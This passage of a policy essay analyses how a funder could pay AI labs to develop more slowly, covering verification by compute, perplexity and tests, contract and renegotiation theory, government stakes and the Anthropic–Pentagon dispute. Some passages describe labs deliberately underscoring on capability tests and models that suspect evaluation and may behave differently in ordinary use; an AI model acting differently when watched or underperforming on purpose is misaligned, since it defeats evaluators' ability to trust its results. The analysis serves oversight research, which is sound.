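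Fines could also partly make up for weak inspections. At month 24, the most inspection that Gan's countries would pay for has a 27 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. A fine of about 0.36 for anyone caught would make compliance worthwhile again. Unlike resuming the race, collecting a fine endangers nobody. When Gan puts the much higher risks of his underlying scenario into the game, the leader would rather keep waiting during the first six months than respond to a breach by racing, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating.

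### Compute, releases and test scores

The computing power a lab uses for training is the easiest sign of its pace to establish, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity and suppliers keep records of them. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project in which each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and labs may train models only in the audited facilities. Rivals can learn some of this themselves from large supply contracts and construction sites.

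How a lab uses its chips is harder to check, because the same chips can serve customers, train a more capable model or run safety experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing power, how much of its research is done by AI and how well staff oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. A lab can also go faster without more chips if it finds better training methods, and a limit on computing power would encourage it to look for them.

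Release dates are public, but they measure a lab's sales decisions better than its research, since a lab could train at full speed and release less. Releases are also too irregular to give a steady reading. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines the two months between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, when the company's score on a general index of capability rose about 8 points. Earlier models had taken roughly six months to gain as much.

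The speed-up implied by this jump depends heavily on which model marks the change in trend. Anthropic estimated that if the trend changed with Opus 4.5, progress went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. If it changed with Opus 4.6, progress went from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, 4.3 times as fast. A lab and its funder could argue for a long time about which figure to use.

Different tests also give different figures for how much progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress in the best models sped up by 90 per cent from April 2024 on Epoch's own index, which combines many tests. On METR's measure, which is based on how long a task a model can complete, the figure was 40 per cent from October 2024. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has units of constant size, as a thermometer does, so nobody can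 say whether a gain from 130 to 140 points is as large as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, a contract cannot require a lab to go at half speed in any exact sense, but it can still forbid the lab to pass a particular score before a particular date.

A lab paid to move slowly would also have a reason to score badly on capability tests. It could test its models carelessly, or leave out the tools and instructions that help them perform well. Most safeguards for AI tests protect against labs that exaggerate their results, so an evaluator would need the means to run the tests itself.

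### Perplexity

OpenAI proposed a simpler measure in November 2026. Labs build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge collection of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, it learns to solve problems and follow instructions by earning rewards for good answers. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts after pretraining. It is

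e^*L*,

where the loss *L* is the average of −ln *q*, and *q* is the probability that the model gave to each fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's abilities come from prediction, so developers should compare how well their models predict and base shared safety standards on the results. He published OpenAI's figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), prediction loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Pachocki expects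 further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Labs would agree on a series of limits based on the loss and other measurements. No lab would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a corresponding milestone. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, a week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

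One advantage of the loss for a funder is that it reflects better training methods, which a count of chips misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a commenter who prefers it to computing power for this reason. The loss is also available as soon as pretraining ends, before the lab has turned the model into a product.

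Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in return but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. A lab can change its loss by changing its training or the format of the test. A limit on pretraining alone would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

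The figures support his view on reinforcement learning. The next table, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compares four OpenAI models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and stopped GPT-4.5, although o3 was 12 points more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

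Each lab also tests its models on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how quickly the labs' losses fall but not the losses themselves. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, whereas Kaplan mentions evaluators inside the labs. A common test would make the losses comparable, but labs could train on the text if it were public, so an independent body would have to keep it secret and run the test itself. That body would also need to know that the lab had handed over its best model, not an earlier one.

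Kaplan wants to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The combination would be harder to game than the loss alone, but it would leave more room for dispute about whether a lab had crossed a threshold.

### Measuring safety

Safety spending is a poor basis for payment because a lab can use the funder's money to replace its own, and can also choose what to call safety. Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning trains models to write code and solve scientific problems, and also to be honest and harmless. An accountant would have no good way to divide the cost of a training run that does both between speed and safety.

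Behavioural tests measure results rather than spending, but recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in one alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so good results are weak evidence of safety, although bad results are still informative. This makes it easier to design a penalty for failing a safety test than a reward for passing one.

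### What evaluators can see and rivals cannot

An outside evaluator with access to a lab can learn far more than a rival can, but may not be able to share it. In November 2026, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

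METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, describes that report as relying substantially on non-public evidence. METR had asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and received answers, so it could judge claims that other readers had to take on trust.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is partly convincing. In Gan's model, the follower gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas, and a follower would want details of how a lab has sped up its research. Gan counts the cost of inspections but not what a country loses by revealing its secrets. If disclosure also speeds up rivals, he underestimates the disadvantage of proving restraint.

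An evaluator can examine a lab's evidence in private and publish only whether the lab has kept to its limit. That would be enough for a funder to trigger a payment, but rivals would have to decide how much they trust the evaluator. As in Bagwell's example, a verdict that is usually right may not change a rival's behavior by itself, but it can if the lab loses money when the evaluator finds that it exceeded its limit.

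The table ranks the measures by their value to a funder that wants to pay for a slower pace, starting with the most useful.

| Measure | Can rivals see it? | Can an evaluator prove it? | How could a lab game it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, from contracts and data centres | Yes, with access to chips and records | Better training methods; calling a training run something else |
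| Perplexity | Only if the lab publishes it | Yes, with a secret test and the right model | More reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | Yes for released models | Partly; the evaluator must bring out the model's full ability | Testing carelessly; holding back the best model |
| Release dates | Yes | Yes | Training at full speed and releasing less |
| Safety tests | Only what the lab or evaluator publishes | A failure, more easily than a pass | Training models to do well on the tests |
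| Safety spending | Only what the lab discloses | The payments, but not what they add | Replacing its own money; relabelling other research |

Compute is the first thing to check, because an inspector can verify it without relying on the lab's account of its own models, and because a lab needs time to find methods that get more from the same chips. A funder could catch some of the gains from better methods by adding a perplexity test after pretraining and a capability test on the finished model. Neither test would detect a model trained in a data centre the inspectors didn't know about, so they would still have to start by counting chips. Release dates are the easiest to observe, but they rank below these checks because they reveal less about what a lab is doing.

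## How a payment for restraint would have to be written

A public funder could also hold a lab to its pledge with a contract under which the lab loses money if it goes too fast. In the examples so far, the funder always knows the lab's speed. A real funder will miss some breaches, so the lab will weigh what it gains by cheating against the chance of having to pay.

### How much money has to be at stake

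Suppose a lab gains *g* by breaking its pledge and forfeits *F* if the funder catches it, which happens with probability *d*. Cheating then costs the lab *dF* on average. A lab that goes by the average keeps its pledge if

*dF* ≥ *g*.

In both of the earlier games, a lab that has pledged a speed of 2 to a rival that believes it would do best to go at 3.5 instead, gaining 2.25. In the first game, where speeds are strategic substitutes, a funder has to pay the lab 6 to make the pledge worthwhile. If the lab must return the 6 when caught, the funder has to catch cheating at least 37.5 per cent of the time to deter it. If the funder can catch it only 10 per cent of the time, the lab must have 22.5 at stake.

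A clawback, which takes money back from a recipient who breaks a condition, can recover no more than the funder has paid. To put 22.5 at stake, the funder would have to pay almost four times what the lab loses by moving slowly, or the lab would have to deposit 16.5 of its own money with a third party. The lab also cannot forfeit more than it has. If all payoffs in the first game were money, a cheating lab would have 12.25 from its business and 6 from the funder, so no contract could deter it if the chance of detection were below about 12 per cent.

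Evaluators may also wrongly accuse honest labs. If they catch 10 per cent of cheats but accuse 2 per cent of honest labs, cheating raises the chance of a forfeit by only 8 percentage points, and the stake has to rise to about 28. An honest lab would then lose 0.56 on average and would want the funder to cover that loss.

Small breaches are harder to deter than large ones. Suppose the chance of detection rises in proportion to the lab's excess speed and reaches 37.5 per cent at a speed of 3.5. With 6 at stake and its rival's speed unchanged, the lab now does best at a speed of 2.75, where it gains 1.69 from the extra speed and has a 19 per cent chance of losing the stake. Keeping the lab at a speed of 2 would take a stake of 12.

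### Work that nobody measures

A penalty or bonus also changes what a lab's staff work on. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure.

In their clearest result, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care goes into it. A job done without care is worthless. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and does not mind how it is split between speed and care. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all of that work into finishing on time, so the homeowner does best to offer no bonus, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

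In less extreme cases, some bonus may be worthwhile. If the contractor is indifferent to risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus reduces to

*v* − *ku*,

where *v* is the value of a little more measured work, *u* is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and *k* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If *v* is 1 and *k* is one half, the best bonus is 0.5 when unmeasured work is worth 1, and nothing when it is worth 2. Above that, the employer should penalise the measured work.

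A lab that earns a bonus for each safety test its model passes has a reason to take people off open-ended work, such as investigating odd behaviour that no test covers. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can encourage a task without measuring it, by reducing the reward for whatever competes with it. A charge on speed encourages safety research in this way, because it reduces the reward for the fast development that competes with it. This is a good reason to tie the payment to a lab's pace instead of its safety.

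They also propose separating the jobs, so that one person does the work that is easy to measure and another does the rest. A funder could do this by penalising a lab for exceeding its pledged pace and giving a separate institute a fixed grant for exploratory safety research.

### Rewriting the contract

A contract can influence a rival only if the parties will still want to enforce it after the rival has responded. *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) considers a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of its market. If the competitor enters anyway, the firm and its workers can rewrite any term that now hurts them both. When everyone has the same information, the competitor foresees this, so the contract does not deter it from entering.

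Schelling's house buyer has the same problem. The third party to his bet collects nothing if he walks away from the purchase, so if the seller insisted on a higher price, the third party would accept a small fee to cancel the bet.

In the second game, where speeds are complements, suppose lab 2 has slowed to 3 because of lab 1's contract. Lab 1 would gain 2.25 by going at 3.5 instead of 2, and it can offer the funder part of that gain. A funder interested only in money would accept, and lab 2 would never have slowed down because it would expect this. Lab 1 values the first small increase above 2 at a rate of 3 per unit, so it can offer an acceptable deal unless the funder loses at least 3 from each unit of lab 1's speed. A funder that cares about the danger is therefore a better counterparty than a neutral one.

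A clause forbidding changes to the contract would probably not help, because courts do not typically stop parties from replacing a contract by mutual agreement, as Dewatripont and Maskin (1990) note in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*. Capital investment is harder to undo than a contract, as *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (Fulghieri and Nagarajan, 1992) points out. A lab that gave up its place in the queue for next year's chips might therefore convince rivals more than one that signed a penalty clause.

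Renegotiation can fail if one party knows less than the other. *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2009) gives an example in which one player makes a high or low offer and a second accepts or rejects it. The second player would gain 1 by accepting a low offer, but would like to commit to rejecting it. It therefore signs a contract under which it pays an outsider 1 less if it rejects an offer. It then loses nothing by rejecting a low offer, so the first player makes a high one. If the first player made a low offer instead, the second would want to change the contract. The outsider would refuse, because it cannot see the offer, would assume it was high and would suspect a trick to reduce its fee.

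This protection does not work in every game, and it would be awkward to use for AI. In the middle range of danger that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the best pledge releases a lab if its rivals race. A funder has to watch the rivals to apply that term, and knowing what they have done also puts it in a good position to renegotiate.

Making the forfeit payable to the rival would be a stronger safeguard, at least in the two games. If lab 1 sped up from 2 to 3.5, it would gain 2.25, but lab 2 would lose 7.5 in the first game and 13.5 in the second, so lab 1's gain would be too small to buy lab 2's consent. However, lab 2 would have a reason to allege breaches, and competition authorities may object to payments between rivals that depend on how fast they develop products.

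### Side deals

A funder and a lab could also secretly cancel the effect of their public contract. For example, a government might collect a forfeit of 6 and then overpay the lab by 6 for an unrelated service. An investor could also promise, without the government's knowledge, to reimburse the lab for any forfeit. The contract would therefore have to forbid such reimbursement and require the lab to disclose its other dealings with the funder.

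The theory gives rivals some reason to ignore contracts they can't see. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that a secret contract between an owner and an agent cannot commit them if everyone knows that the two have the same preferences over income and effort and that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing an agent. These conditions usually don't hold in practice, and terms meant only to motivate the agent or share risk may then also commit the agent. For instance, a rival might reasonably believe that a lab's safety staff have long-term contracts, because the lab needs such contracts to recruit them.

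It is more realistic to treat a government subsidy as a public contract that the parties may secretly rewrite. Gerratana and Koçkesen report that Caillaud, Jullien and Picard studied such contracts in 1995, in a setting where agents receive private information after any rewriting. Whether the public version still has an effect depends on whether the players' choices are substitutes or complements, and on whether each player's action helps or hurts the other.

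### What the lab would promise

The designs in the next table differ in what someone has to verify and who bears the cost.

| Design | What someone must verify | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | That no computing power trains or improves models | Customers, who wait for better models, and the lab unless a funder compensates it |
| Development deadline | How late each milestone is, compared with full speed | The public, if safety research needs longer |
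| Risk ceiling | The monthly risk of catastrophe | Customers and the lab, through delay |
| Subsidy for passing a safety audit | That the lab's plans will reach a set level of safety | The government |
| Penalty for failing the audit | The same | The lab that fails |
| Rewards and penalties between labs | Whether each lab took precautions | The lab that rewards or punishes |
| Windfall clause | The winner's profits and donations | The winner |
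| Technology in return for leaving the race | That one side has stopped and the other is sharing | The leader, in knowledge |

#### A pause, a deadline or a risk ceiling

Nobody knows how quickly safety research reduces danger, and the terms of a contract decide who bears that uncertainty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that rules on how a lab uses its computing power fix the dates of development but let the risk vary. If the contract instead sets a ceiling on monthly risk, the length of the delay varies. In Gan's example, a ceiling delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

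Gan's deadline limits how late any milestone may be, so that a foreign rival cannot catch up. A government might want to promise both a ceiling on danger and a deadline. In the example, development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows up to 30. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17.2 months. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as expected, it will take more than 30 months, and nobody can keep both promises. A lab that had staked money on them would lose it even if it had not cheated.

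If research is at least 69 per cent as productive as expected, the lab can keep both promises by doing only safety research for a year. Computing power quadruples in that time, so the lab can then develop its models at the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. With research at 69 per cent of expected productivity, this cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent. But customers get nothing for 30 months, so a funder would have to replace the lab's revenue for that period. If the government could rule out research being less productive than expected, customers could lose as little as 4.1 per cent of the value of five years' service instead of 13 per cent.

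A pause is easier to verify than a level of risk, but the contract has to specify when the pause starts as well as how long it lasts. In Gan's analysis, a 12-month pause at the start of the 18-month period cuts the probability of catastrophe to 15 per cent if the freed computing power goes to safety research. Pausing in roughly the last month adds more danger than it removes, because the lab is already running a dangerous model and little development remains that the new safety knowledge could make safer. Gan assumes throughout that labs comply, so these figures estimate the value of a pause only if the lab keeps its promise.

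#### Rewards and penalties

A government could instead pay for a level of safety and let the lab decide how to reach it. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of further work on Jensen and colleagues' model, compares three policies: a discount on safety research only, a subsidy on all spending for labs whose plans pass a safety audit, and a penalty for labs that fail one. Roughly speaking, all three do more for safety than cheap compute provided without conditions. The two audit-based policies can be much more effective than the discount, both in cost and in safety.

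A lab qualifies for the audited subsidy only if it will still be safe enough after receiving it, which prevents a lab chosen for its caution from using public money to speed up. The auditor therefore has to predict the effect of the lab's spending plans, which is much harder than checking that it has spent the money. The comparison shows what an accurate audit would be worth but gives little guidance on how to conduct one.

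Penalties cost the government nothing if labs obey them. According to the summary, labs may welcome penalties, and even prefer severe ones, if the penalties also stop competitors from cutting corners. The two games fully support this only when the labs' speeds are complements. When they are substitutes, a lab that accepts a penalty alone ends up worse off, so the government has to pay that lab to accept it, bind both labs at once, or impose the penalty by law.

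*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that whether rewards or penalties work better depends on how well the risk is known. In their model, teams that skip precautions advance faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains, and successful strategies spread by imitation. If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, careful teams prevail without help when the risk of a setback is above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, everyone would be better off being careful, but recklessness still spreads. Below 33 per cent, the extra speed is worth the risk.

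In the middle range of risk, penalties generally work better than rewards, even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender. Below that range, strong penalties can deter teams from taking worthwhile risks, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high. But in their model, a setback harms only the team that took the risk. If it also harmed everyone else, fewer risks would be worth taking and the case against strong penalties would be weaker.

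In this model, teams reward or punish one another by changing each other's speed, for example by sharing knowledge with careful teams or refusing to work with reckless ones. Rewarding another team slows the team that does it, so careful teams do better if they leave the rewarding to others, and few teams end up offering rewards. A government could provide the rewards instead, but if it wants a slower race it should reward careful teams with money, because the rewards in the model make them faster.

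#### Giving away the prize

A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to donate much of their profits to good causes if those profits are extremely large. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack add one to the *Racing to the Precipice* model. In that model, the highest level of safety the leading lab can choose without being overtaken equals its lead divided by the labs' enmity. The clause reduces what the other lab gains by overtaking the leader, so the leader can be safer without losing.

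With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can be 40 per cent safe. Suppose both labs value a donated dollar at 80 cents. If they each pledge to donate half the prize, the leader can be 72 per cent safe, and its payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 even after the donation. If they pledge about 65 per cent, the leader can be completely safe and its payoff rises to 0.87.

Labs may be willing to sign before they know who will lead. In the paper's main example, two labs each gain from pledging the whole prize if they value a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. More competitors make the race more dangerous and the clause more attractive. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no lab gives up anything by signing alone.

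An accountant can verify profits much more easily than an evaluator can verify safety. But the money is hard to collect because it falls due only after one lab has won. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings. They find that labs usually still prefer to have the clause once they know who is ahead, but this finding applies to labs that are still racing. A lab that has already won safely gains nothing more by paying. In the condition *dF* ≥ *g*, *d* is then the chance of collecting the money, which could be low even if everyone knows the lab owes it.

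#### Paying with technology

Cash payments can fail to secure restraint even when both sides initially want a deal. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two countries racing towards transformative AI, in which the leader can pay the follower to stop. An upfront payment fails if nobody can enforce the deal, because the follower can take the money and keep racing. If the leader makes regular payments instead, the follower falls further behind, and the leader stops paying once the follower is no longer a threat. The follower can foresee this, so the deal may never begin.

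The leader can instead share older technology each time it makes a discovery, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader stops sharing, the follower can still return to the race. Stafford and Trager find cases where sharing works and cash does not, and others where only cash works. When winning matters a great deal, sharing may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one example, both sides cooperate if the follower is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it would rather race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader would rather not share.

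These deals can sometimes work even when monitoring is poor. For example, if the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, the leader can share technology on a fixed schedule. Secret research by the follower is a greater problem when transformative AI seems close, because the follower then has a better chance of winning before the leader finds out.

Stafford and Trager compare their proposal with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounced nuclear weapons gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Many of these states objected to the original American and Soviet draft, and the final treaty guaranteed them that access. Some studies find that states given civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, but one of them also finds that states that signed the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme.

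Stafford and Trager's argument against regular cash payments also applies to a government that pays a lab each year to go slowly. If the lab's rivals don't slow down, the lab falls further behind, its pace matters less to the overall danger, and the government has less reason to renew the payment. The lab would therefore want the money in advance, while the government would want to pay only after the lab had kept its pledge. A third party could hold the full sum from the start, release it in stages as evaluators confirmed the lab's pace, and pay the rest to someone other than the government if the lab broke its pledge.

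## Whether the government is a credible backer

A public contract can convince a lab's rivals only if they expect the government to enforce it. Trade models usually assume that firms believe the government, but a government can revise a subsidy after firms have acted. A government also has more reasons than usual to release an AI lab from its pledge. It may want the lab's models for its armed forces, own shares in the lab, or fear that a foreign rival will get ahead.

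### How much doubt a pledge can bear

Take the earlier game in which the labs' speeds are strategic complements and lab 1 has signed a contract that charges it 3 per unit of speed. Suppose the government may secretly waive the charge before the labs choose their speeds. Lab 1 knows whether the charge was waived, but lab 2 has to guess. The table shows the outcomes when the government enforces the contract. As before, lab 1's payoff excludes the charge.

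| Chance of enforcement, in lab 2's view | Lab 2's speed | Lab 1's speed | Lab 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 2.5 | 13.8 |
| 25% | 3.75 | 2.4 | 15.8 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 2.25 | 17.8 |
| 75% | 3.25 | 2.1 | 19.9 |
| 100% | 3 | 2 | 22 |

Without a contract lab 1 gets 16, so the contract helps it only if lab 2 puts the chance of enforcement at 28 per cent or more. This threshold is harder to meet than it looks, because the contract has to last through several generations of models. If lab 2 thinks the government has an 80 per cent chance of keeping to its terms in any one year, the chance that it keeps to them for five years is 33 per cent. For six years the chance is 26 per cent, which is below the threshold, so lab 1 would be better off without the contract.

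Doubt about whether the government will collect also raises the amount a lab must have at stake. In the earlier example, a forfeit of 6 is just enough to deter cheating if evaluators catch 37.5 per cent of it and the government always collects. If the government lets the lab off half the time, the forfeit has to be 12.

### Stakes and bailouts

Most of the American proposals of 2026 would give the public a share in the labs. On 5 June, President Trump confirmed that his administration was considering stakes in the leading AI companies, according to *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026). OpenAI had discussed the idea with the White House for over a year, and its plan was to donate shares to a fund that could pay dividends to American households. A few days before Trump's confirmation, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government take 50 per cent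 of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5 per cent stake in the company. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation and might need an act of Congress (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). Sam Altman wanted all the leading AI companies to give the same share, according to Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

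In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as sitting out the proposed fund. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that both the company and the administration later denied discussing a stake. In an interview published on 1 October, Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise the labs, but when asked why the government did not take shares in them, he replied, "I might."

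These reports mention no condition on pace for the stakes Trump has considered, OpenAI's 5 per cent, Altman's industry-wide version or Sanders's 50 per cent. OpenAI's plan would also move wealth from the lab to the public, whereas a subsidy does the opposite.

Owning shares would give the government a financial reason to oppose delay. Trump told TIME that the government had made about $60 billion on its 10 per cent stake in Intel, the chipmaker, which suggests he would judge a stake in a lab by its financial return. If a delay reduced OpenAI's March valuation by a tenth, the public would lose about $4 billion on a 5 per cent stake and $43 billion on a 50 per cent stake. Taxpayers might well accept either loss to avoid a catastrophe, but the officials who enforced the delay would have to explain the loss. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also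 points to the conflict between owning a company and regulating it.

Altman's version has an advantage that its supporters may not have intended. Equal stakes in every American lab would give the government a reason to hold each of them back, because it would share the losses that one lab's broken pledge caused the others. In the game above, lab 1 would gain 2.25 by breaking its pledge, and lab 2 would lose 13.5. A government that owned part of lab 1 alone would share the gain, while one with equal stakes in both labs would share a net loss of 11.25. It would still lose overall if the speeds were substitutes, since lab 2 would then lose 7.5. The government would not have this reason for restraint if the losses fell on labs abroad. It might also use its stakes to keep prices high for customers.

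A stake can give the government control as well as profit. Deutscher notes that US Steel gave the government a "golden share" to win approval for its merger with Nippon Steel. The share lets the government veto the closure of production facilities, among other decisions. A similar share in a lab could carry a veto over large training runs without entitling the government to any profit. But the US Steel veto protects production, and a government that wanted faster AI could also use its influence over a lab to speed it up.

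The debate over bailouts began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and added that if one frontier company failed, others would take its place. The debate concerned who should bear the losses on data centres and did not address how fast the labs should go.

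Sacks's refusal is easier to believe if the government can manage without any particular lab. The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for the opposite case, in which a firm takes risks because it expects the state to rescue it. The same expectation would weaken a restraint contract. If collecting a forfeit might bankrupt a lab whose models the government uses every day, the lab may reasonably expect the government not to collect it.

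### The White House Accord

The labs' main agreement with the government involves no funding that anyone has reported. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Five of the companies develop frontier models (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, makes the chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls that companies should set up:

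- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

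The accord sets no penalties, no new regulatory requirements and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering this. A law with the same terms as the accord could punish a company for skipping an audit but not for developing AI too fast.

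The outside audits could still help a funder, because a restraint contract requires someone with access to the lab. But as Mascellino describes the accord, the auditors report to the company's board. A rival would learn nothing from them unless the company chose to publish the results.

### What happened when Anthropic kept its restrictions

Nobody has yet seen how the US government treats a lab it pays to go slowly. The closest case is its treatment of a lab that refused to drop limits on the military's use of its models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

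American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance with these terms in place.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI services contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

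Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The government formally applied the label in early March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in an earlier order that the government had never before applied that label to a domestic company.

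The government's case is about who should control military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them for permission to make an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

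Anthropic replied that it accepted the military's right to make military decisions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. The restrictions were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, or alter or switch off a model once the department had it. Amodei said the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

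Anthropic sued in two courts under different laws, and the courts ruled differently. On 27 August the district court in California found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising the government. The court pointed out that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally declared the company a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the opinion. The California case depended on a law about adversaries who might sabotage a system, while the appeals court applied a broader 2018 law that covers manipulation by any person, whatever the motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that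 the department could not keep using old versions forever. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

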